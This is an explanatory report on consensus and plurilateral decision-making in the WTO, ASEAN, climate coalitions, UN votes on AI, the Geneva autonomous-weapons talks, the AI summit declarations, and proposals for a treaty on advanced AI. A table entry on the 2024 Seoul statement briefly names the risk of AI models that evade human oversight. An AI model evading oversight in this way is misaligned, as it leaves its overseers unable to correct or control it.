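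Members outside an agreement still have some power, because they can object when a participant asks the WTO to certify its new schedule. About 70 members agreed on rules for licensing service companies, but India and South Africa delayed certification until early 2024. Several participants have since added the rules to their schedules, according to RIS, a think tank in New Delhi.

A closed agreement reserves its benefits for the governments that accept it. The WTO's founding treaty lists such agreements in Annex 4. The parties to the one on government procurement, for example, let each other's companies bid for public contracts. India is not a party, so Indian companies do not get that right.

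Limiting an agreement's benefits to its signatories prevents free-riding, but the governments that would be excluded have to approve it first. Under Article X:9, ministers can add an agreement to Annex 4 "exclusively by consensus", so they cannot take the vote that Article IX allows on most other matters.

### India and the investment agreement

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would require governments to publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify their permits. It has 131 participants, or 79% of the WTO's members, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). They have asked 12 times, first in Abu Dhabi in 2024, to add it to Annex 4, which contains the WTO agreements that bind only the members that accept them. At least one member has blocked the request each time.

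By the Yaoundé conference, "virtually all members but one" wanted the IFD Agreement in the WTO, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026). India was the exception. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, cited Gandhi and praised India's "courage to stand alone", according to Lokmat Times' *India refuses to back IFD Agreement at WTO MC14*.

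India would not have to join the agreement, and the EU says the benefits would reach every WTO member anyway. India's first objection is that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate. Third World Network reports that in December 2025 India argued that the General Council had "expressly dropped" the subject from the Doha programme in 2004. The council did drop it, but its decision ruled out negotiations only during the Doha Round, and members have disagreed since 2015 about whether that round still exists.

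India's second reason, that agreements among some members erode the WTO's foundational principles, has a precedent. In 1979 a group of mostly rich GATT members wrote optional codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. The Uruguay Round package included versions of most of these codes, so a developing country that had stayed out in 1979 became subject to those rules anyway in 1995.

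India also objects because it wants a permanent solution on food stocks and will have less to bargain with if other members can get their new rules separately.

On 16 September 2026 India circulated "guiding principles" for "developing safeguards". The Indian Express (2026) quotes its main conditions:

- Staying out of an agreement must not prejudice a member's rights or interests within the WTO.
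- Special treatment for developing countries must be central to the rules.
- Plurilateral talks must not draw attention and negotiators away from subjects that matter to poorer members.
- They must not use up the WTO's limited budget, including money for technical assistance.

A few days earlier, India had hosted a summit of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. The summit declaration recognised the need for "appropriate pathways" to bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO. China is a leading supporter of the investment agreement and wants a "middle way" between all members moving together and nobody moving, according to South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026).

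India may not have moved much. Batra (2026), in *Brics and beyond*, considers the paper mostly a restatement of India's old position. The conditions are vague enough to support either reading. A short clause protecting outsiders' legal rights might satisfy the first condition, but almost any agreement affects outsiders' "interests" in some way. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) asks whether India would admit the investment agreement before members settle the whole reform package. If not, India would be recreating the single undertaking. The EU has already said that the agreement should not be made to wait for wider reform.

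India has more sympathisers than its isolation in Yaoundé suggests. In October the ACP Group of 64 African, Caribbean and Pacific members insisted that plurilateral agreements "must concern issues within the WTO mandate", which is also India's first argument. Yet 40 of them take part in the investment agreement. A government may support this agreement and still fear what a general right to make such agreements would lead to.

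### The e-commerce agreement

Supporters of the e-commerce agreement failed to get it into Annex 4 in February and December 2025, so they decided to apply it anyway. On 28 March 2026, 66 members with about 70% of world trade adopted "interim arrangements", according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint press release from the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments. The agreement will take effect once 45 members have accepted it, but only for those that have accepted it.

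The participants will recognise electronic contracts and invoices, protect online consumers and restrict spam. They will not charge each other customs duties on electronic transmissions, although they may review this after five years. This is much the same promise that the full membership let lapse in Yaoundé two days later.

The negotiations were slow even in a smaller group. According to Council of the EU documents, 71 members began exploratory work in 2017, 77 confirmed in January 2019 that they would negotiate, and 71 circulated the final text in December 2024. The text contains no binding rules on moving data across borders, which many business groups had wanted most. The United States withdrew its support for such rules in 2023 and is not a participant. A group of about 90 governments can also have reluctant members, and it has to satisfy them in much the same way as the full membership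 does.

The number of participants in the E-Commerce Agreement had risen to 67 by June 2026, and their coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for the 45th ratification, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. The Swiss government is consulting on ratification until 28 January 2027.

### The dispute over the depositary

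The participants named the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as the agreement's depositary. A depositary keeps the original text, receives ratifications and tells the parties about them. The text also requires the WTO's secretariat to service the agreement, although the agreement is not part of the WTO's rules.

India and Pakistan put the e-commerce deal's WTO status on the General Council's agenda in July. Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's content but objected that nobody had consulted the other members about using WTO institutions. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements were operating. The United States and Brazil, which normally support plurilateral work, also raised questions, and the United States said the deal was "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

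The legal argument is over whether the WTO's director-general may serve as depositary for agreements outside the WTO, which the WTO treaty does not explicitly address. In *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity*, Mohamadieh (2026) notes that Article XIV makes the director-general the depositary of the WTO's own agreements, including those in Annex 4, and argues that the role goes no further. The WTO replied that nothing in its treaty "precludes" the director-general from serving other agreements, Third World Network reports. It also cited the international law of treaties and UN practice. The EU agrees with the WTO. According to Trade β Blog, the United States repeated in October that Director-General Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to accept the role.

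Either reading of the treaty is defensible, but the choice of depositary matters little because, as Mohamadieh notes, the participants could name one of their own governments instead. The secretariat's help matters more, because all 166 members pay for it. According to Third World Network, Okonjo-Iweala said the resources involved were limited and participants would have to consider how to manage any further support.

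India also has a larger interest in whether a group can use the WTO's name and staff without getting its agreement into Annex 4, because India's power to block additions to Annex 4 would then matter much less. The participants would still lack the WTO's normal dispute procedures and would still have to give outsiders everything the existing rules promise, but that may not be much of a handicap for an agreement on electronic signatures.

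### ASEAN minus X in practice

ASEAN members have used the minus X formula, which their charter limits to economic commitments, mainly to let slower members catch up. Since 2003, two or more members have been able to open their services markets to each other before the rest join. The air travel agreements that members signed in 2009 and 2010 took effect among the first to ratify them. Indonesia delayed ratifying because it worried about competition for its airlines. All ten members had ratified by 2016, although Indonesia opened only five airports. Waiting did not hurt Indonesia much, and the other members could start flights between their own airports without it.

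Abdul Rahman Yaacob, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants members to use the formula in security crises too. One of his examples is a joint military group for disaster relief, created in 2015, which still has no dedicated equipment or permanent command. The formula might help willing members pay for a command and train together. It would not help them deploy the group, which can go in only when the affected country asks for it.

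Yaacob also points to the 1980s, when ASEAN members wanted Vietnam to withdraw from Cambodia but disagreed about how to achieve this. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, later joined by the CIA, secretly supplied weapons to non-communist Cambodian fighters. This shows that a few members can act without the rest. It also suggests why members might not want a formal rule for doing so. Because the three governments acted outside ASEAN, the other members did not have to answer for what they did.

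ASEAN members resist using the "ASEAN minus X" formula in security matters largely because opting out would not protect them from the consequences. If nine of the 11 members issued an ASEAN statement criticising China, Beijing would learn which two had refused, and those two could no longer present ASEAN's silence as the group's decision. A member with a rebellion at home also has to consider that the others might one day want to act against it.

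ASEAN members do sometimes go ahead in smaller groups. ASEAN's 2007 convention on counter-terrorism took effect after only six ratifications. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore have coordinated patrols in the Malacca Strait since 2004, outside ASEAN's formal structure, and Thailand joined them later. Both efforts were directed at criminals or armed groups rather than at any member government.

### Climate coalitions

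Governments that want to go further than the COP's decisions have formed coalitions alongside it. Nobody can veto these coalitions, because they do not claim to decide for the other parties.

| Coalition | Who started it | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering Past Coal Alliance | Britain and Canada, 2017 | About 60 national governments, with cities and companies | China and India |
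| Global Methane Pledge | The United States and the EU, 2021 | About 160 parties | China, India and Russia |
| Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance | Costa Rica and Denmark, 2021 | A small group of national and regional governments | All of the ten largest oil-producing countries |
| Belém declaration on fossil fuels and the Santa Marta process | Colombia and the Netherlands, 2025 | 24 countries signed the declaration | The United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia |

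The Santa Marta process began in Belém, where the official texts did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels. Colombia and the Netherlands invited willing governments to a separate conference in April 2026 in Santa Marta, a Colombian port that exports coal. The 24 signatories of the declaration included Australia, Mexico, Spain, Kenya and several Pacific island states. Australia, one of the world's largest exporters of coal and gas, had something to lose from such a transition. But the declaration is not binding, and the process could not stop Saudi Arabia and Russia from resisting similar wording in Antalya that November.

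As the table shows, fewer governments usually join when members have to commit to more. The methane pledge has about 160 participants, which agree to contribute to a collective cut of 30% by 2030 without individual targets. Hardly any governments have joined the alliance whose members agree to end oil and gas production.

### When is a smaller group enough?

A group of only some states works best when its members mainly benefit from what they do for each other. Two countries that recognise each other's electronic invoices save their companies money even if India does not recognise them. Each new participant makes joining more attractive, and nobody gains by staying out. The investment agreement is an even easier case, because a government can simplify its own permits without any treaty. India denies the participants a formal place in the WTO by keeping the agreement out of Annex 4, but it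 does not prevent most of the reforms.

A group of states can also succeed if its members account for nearly all of the activity in question, as in the Information Technology Agreement, or if they can keep the benefits to themselves, as in the Agreement on Government Procurement.

Going ahead without the objectors is not enough when their behaviour is the problem. A trade expert quoted in The Indian Express' *India was against plurilateral deals. Is that stance shifting after BRICS summit* (2026) says that an agreement to cut farm subsidies would be irrelevant if the rich countries that pay them did not join. Similarly, China and India burn about 70% of the world's coal, so most of the burning would continue even if every other country stopped. With oil, outsiders can also offset the cuts. If a coalition cut production by a million barrels a day, the price would rise and other producers would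 pump more. If they replaced half, the world would use only 500,000 barrels a day less.

The governments left out can lose influence even if the agreement stays open to them. A country that joins the e-commerce agreement in 2030 will have to accept a text that others wrote. This gives small members a reason to join negotiations they have barely enough staff to follow. The governments that go ahead also lose some bargaining power. Once the e-commerce participants have promised each other duty-free downloads, none of them can offer another participant that promise in return for lower farm tariffs.

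In December 2025 the United States warned that blocking the smaller agreements could drive countries to negotiate outside the WTO, according to a Reuters report in the Manitoba Co-operator. The number of regional trade agreements in force rose from 283 in 2016 to 380 by January 2026 (United States Studies Centre, 2026). Governments have many reasons to sign these, so deadlock at the WTO explains only part of the rise. *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (Trade β Blog, 2026) warns that costs and uncertainty will rise for everyone if trade rules split into many small agreements. A company that exports to 20 countries, for example, might have to follow ten sets of rules instead of one.

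Members of a group can sometimes give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. The EU is trying a milder measure for carbon. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, cement and some other goods into the EU have owed a charge for the emissions from making them, which reduces the advantage of producing where emitting carbon is free. India and other exporters call this disguised protectionism. The charge applies only to goods imported into the EU, so a steelmaker that sells only at home can ignore it.

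## How have governments adopted joint texts on AI?

The UN General Assembly has adopted some resolutions on AI without a vote and others by recorded vote. The hosts of AI summits have instead published declarations that each government could choose to sign. These procedures differ mainly in the effect of one government's refusal. It can prevent the General Assembly from adopting a resolution without a vote, but it can't stop the required majority from voting for the resolution or other governments from signing a declaration.

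Suppose 190 of the UN's 193 members accept a strongly worded text on AI and three do not. If the sponsors want the General Assembly to adopt it without a vote, the three have some leverage, because any of them can demand a vote and make the disagreement visible. The sponsors may weaken the wording to avoid that. If they accept a recorded vote, the text passes by 190 to 3 and the record shows which three opposed it. If the text is a declaration open for signature, 190 governments sign it and the other three do not. The three could block the text outright only in a body that requires consensus, such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

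The resolutions and summit declarations are not legally binding. Governments have fought harder over the Geneva talks, partly because those talks could eventually produce a binding treaty.

### Resolutions without a vote

The United States introduced the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a way to speed up development in poorer countries. The American representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that China was among the 123 co-sponsors.

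On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities, also without a vote. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes the resolution's aim as closing the divides between and within countries. The United States co-sponsored it, although Bloomberg (2024) called it largely symbolic and part of a "tug of war" between Washington and Beijing. The two rivals could easily support each other's texts because both encouraged cooperation, imposed no duties and left out military AI.

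In August 2025 the Assembly went further and created a scientific panel of 40 experts, to report every year on AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue, where all governments could discuss how to govern it. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its core priorities, including help with building capacity. Developing countries had presumably wanted stronger wording on capacity building.

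The United States let the resolution pass, although it was willing to object that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

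### The vote on the panel's members

Six months later, in February 2026, the United States objected to the panel when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts the secretary-general had recommended. The American representative asked for a recorded vote, registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", and called both the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

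Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reports. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, saying that he managed a leading Russian state bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one expert and still support the other 39.

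Under a strict consensus rule, either the United States or Ukraine could have held up the appointments. The Assembly instead approved them by vote despite both countries' objections, and the experts began their three-year terms on 12 February. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, and Mexico were on the winning side, but both complained that the United States had called a vote. Their complaints suggest why sponsors sometimes accept weaker wording to avoid a vote, even when they are sure to win.

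The result was also less overwhelming than it looks, because only 121 members voted or abstained and the other 72 took no part. Nobody knows how many of the 72 were avoiding a choice between the United States and the majority and how many were simply absent.

### Recorded votes on military AI

Governments have handled military AI differently, by voting. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has voted on similar resolutions every year since. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. The committee votes on most of its texts, including 49 of 63 in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), so the votes on autonomous weapons do not show that AI is unusually divisive.

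| Date | Subject of the text | For–against–abstaining | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development | No vote | Introduced the text |
| July 2024 | AI capacity in developing countries | No vote | Co-sponsored it |
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Let it pass |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Voted against |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Voted against |
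| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117–2–2 | Demanded the vote and voted against |

The general resolution on military AI did little more than arrange three days of informal meetings in Geneva for states to exchange views. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States seems to have objected to where the process might lead rather than to anything in the text.

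The nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. All but Russia had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so those three presumably objected to something else about the resolution, such as the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. A recorded vote therefore shows which states rejected a text, but not whether they agreed with its main point. Consensus can also obscure states' views, because those that stay silent may disagree.

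The number of states supporting the resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed. The First Committee approved the 2023 text by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, after 11 separate votes on its provisions, the United Nations reports. It approved the next one by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns to ban such weapons. In 2025 the committee approved the text by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports, and the full Assembly approved it a month later by 164 to 6. The two 2025 counts differ mostly because of which states attended.

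The opponents have changed more than the vote totals. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the opponents or abstainers in December 2025. The United States did not oppose in 2023 but voted against in December 2025. China abstained both times. For a weapons treaty, these shifts matter much more than whether 156 or 164 countries vote in favour.

### What the Global Dialogue produced

The first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary describes the discussions and "emerging areas of convergence", with recurring themes such as bridging global AI divides, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, and protecting children and human rights. Because governments did not have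 to approve it line by line, none could block it, but they are also not committed to what it contains. ASEAN's chairs also issue their own summaries when ministers cannot agree on a communiqué.

CADE reports that 163 countries and more than 3,000 people attended, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, far more governments took part than had voted to appoint the panel.

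The United States also took part, five months after calling the Dialogue an overreach. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, which makes it easy to attend. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

In its first report, presented at the session, the scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel therefore gave the Dialogue findings but no proposals for governments to accept or reject.

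Its future is less secure than the panel's. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not mandated any after that, as participants noted in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts booby traps, blinding lasers and some other arms. Its 128 parties can add rules on new weapons in protocols, which bind the states that accept them. The parties decide by consensus, even on whether to start negotiating a protocol.

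At the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits on autonomous weapons, and the parties returned the issue to a group of government experts. The United States said it preferred a non-binding text clarifying what international law already required. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

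In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted a voluntary code could both accept this. The climate conference in Durban had started its talks in the same way, with a mandate that left the legal form open. The Dutch chair of the experts then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each session.

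By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining these weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

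The parties had agreed on a text before the November 2026 review conference, but not on what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November and instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

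The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well the parties were applying the convention's existing rules.

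Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". It is slightly stronger than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now develop an instrument, instead of a set of elements for one, and address its legal force. But they could still recommend a voluntary code, and a later meeting of the parties must decide by consensus what to do with their recommendation.

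### How much did the consensus rule matter in Geneva?

A month before the conference, the First Committee had voted in New York on much the same question. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported the result, and the Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The opponents lost that vote, but they got most of what they wanted in Geneva, where largely the same governments decided by consensus. This is fairly strong evidence that the consensus rule weakened the mandate.

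About 70 governments had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the experts' text. That is a better measure of serious support for a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, because such a vote commits a government to very little. The 70 are a little over half of the convention's 128 parties, and a two-thirds majority would take 86. Some of the other parties would probably have accepted a negotiation they had not publicly asked for, but a two-thirds rule would not have guaranteed one.

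Supporters of a treaty could also leave Geneva and take a text to the General Assembly, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Or they could negotiate among willing states and put pressure on the rest, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. According to Stern, campaigners were already recommending leaving Geneva in 2021. The parties have instead agreed to spend two more years there, presumably because many of them doubt the value of a treaty without Russia and the United States. A drawback of each two-year mandate is that armies will have bought more of these weapons by the time it ends.

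### Four summits

The AI summits began outside the UN, and their hosts chose whom to invite and what to discuss. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries represented there, including the United States and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union.

Governments adopted two main texts at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a more specific statement, agreeing to work on shared thresholds for when an AI model's risks would be too severe without safeguards. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

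France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement had about 60 signatories, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration received 91 endorsements, this time including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

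| Summit text | Backing | What it said about dangers | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To identify shared risks and develop policies suited to them |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks could come from models that help to make chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight | To work on common risk thresholds |
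| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, among several other priorities | To keep addressing risks to reliable information |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 91 endorsements | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" | No binding commitments, only voluntary initiatives |

The Paris statement praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. It contained no risk thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris.

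The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had nearly opposite complaints. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. The drafters could hardly have satisfied both, because adding more on governance and security might have persuaded Britain to sign but would have made the text even less attractive to the Americans.

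Neither refusal stopped the others from signing. Under a consensus rule, France would have had to rewrite the statement or go without one. An open declaration avoids that choice, but the country with most of the world's AI computing power did not sign, and no number of other signatures could make up for its absence.

### Did wider support weaken the texts?

Joint texts on AI seem to have gained more support when they were less specific about its dangers. From most to least specific, the texts are Seoul, Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and support increases in the same order. If specificity and support were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of a perfect match among four texts. But support also grew almost steadily over time, so anything else that changed between 2023 and 2026 would match it about as well.

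The AI summits differed partly in whom the hosts invited. All 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley summit supported its declaration, so that number reflects Britain's choice of guests and doesn't measure how many governments would have accepted the word "catastrophic". France and India invited many more countries to their summits.

Later hosts also changed the topic before countries began negotiating the text. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its the AI Action Summit, and India called its the AI Impact Summit. France wanted investment for its own AI industry, and India wanted to discuss development. Hosts with these priorities would probably have written less about catastrophic risk even if only 28 countries had attended, as in Britain.

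Larger guest lists may have pushed declarations in the same direction as the hosts' priorities did. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Adding dozens of developing countries to a summit would therefore shift its declaration towards access to AI, even if none of them objected to the language on safety. Critics can easily mistake this change of emphasis for dilution.

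A change of government explains much of what the United States did. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The best evidence comes from the General Assembly, where the United States voted for a resolution on military AI under President Biden and, a year later, against a similar one under the same procedure. Britain also changed government between Bletchley and Paris. Three days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so it was also moving away from the word "safety" at home.

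The same US administration refused the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a change of government cannot explain the different decisions. The content of the texts probably mattered. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the declaration relied on voluntary measures, so the United States could endorse it without giving anything up. The Americans may also have wanted to please their Indian hosts.

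China's decisions also fit the claim. It supported the Bletchley Declaration's general warning but not the Seoul statement, which was more specific about thresholds. It then supported the joint texts from Paris and New Delhi. However, China gave no detailed public reasons for not supporting the Seoul statement, and it may have objected to the other participants as much as to the text.

Modest content is not enough to win wide support for a text. The Paris statement is the clearest example. It was weaker on safety than the Bletchley Declaration, yet two of that declaration's most important supporters did not sign it, one of them partly because it had too little substance. In the summer of 2026, only 35 countries, including the United States itself, backed a US statement in favour of AI-led growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. A few weeks later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries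 signed an agreement to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese agreement involves a greater commitment because it creates an institution, but governments could also see signing either text as taking a side. The New Delhi declaration was easier to endorse in that respect because both the United States and China endorsed it.

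## What does this imply for an agreement on advanced AI?

No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets its parties exempt national security activities. People who want to limit the most advanced systems disagree about which governments would have to consent to the limits and what a single government should be able to block afterwards.

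### Who should agree first?

The case for a universal UN process rests mainly on legitimacy. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI found that seven countries took part in all seven of the international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. The advisory body recommended the scientific panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly later created. It did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, though it thought one might become necessary.

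*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more ambitious UN route, in which governments would first agree on a broad treaty and then add protocols on particular risks, much as they did with the climate convention. China also favours a large role for the UN. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, it backed multilateral rules and a UN role for military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

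Others would start with the states that matter most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft's introduction that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

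Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would instead begin with the United States and its allies, which would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, and keep advanced chips from those that refused. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes a related plan in which an international organisation would certify countries, not companies, as having adequate rules. Members would refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country or to import products made with the help of its AI. No country could veto the scheme by staying out, but staying out would be expensive, as it was for countries outside the WTO in 1995.

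The third position is that an agency should be able to act without everyone's consent. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They did not discuss voting, but the IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by simple majority. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems. Its members would ban anyone else from building them.

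*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes a different model for a joint project, based on the organisation that 11 countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes were proportional to their stakes, and the United States began with 61%. On important matters, a proposal needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any such proposal but needed partners to pass one.

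### How many consents would be enough?

According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so their two governments could probably restrict about 90% of it between them. The other 191 UN members share the rest. Under Intelsat's rule, a decision would need 87.5% of the votes. If votes were proportional to computing power, China would have a veto as well as the United States, because all the countries except China would together have only 85%.

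These figures are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found the same split, but estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Counting machines by location also doesn't show who is using them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

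A limit on chips would need a different set of governments. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments can each weaken a limit by declining to enforce it. El Balad reports that the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill to tighten export controls and said that such controls were his own country's decision. Taiwan poses a problem for a UN treaty because it is a member of the WTO but not of the UN.

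Leaving out most countries makes agreement easier only up to a point. Suppose the United States and China would each accept a text with probability 0.3, and each of the other 191 UN members with probability 0.99. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone accepts is 1.3%. Leaving out the 191 raises the chance to only 9%.

The 118 countries with no part in the earlier initiatives would also have a fair complaint about a bilateral deal, because it could determine how much computing power they might ever own, or whether they could buy chips at all. They could not block the deal, but they could host data centres for companies trying to avoid its limits. A small founding group would therefore have some reason to offer them access to AI services and a real say over later rules, as well as an invitation to sign.

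### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

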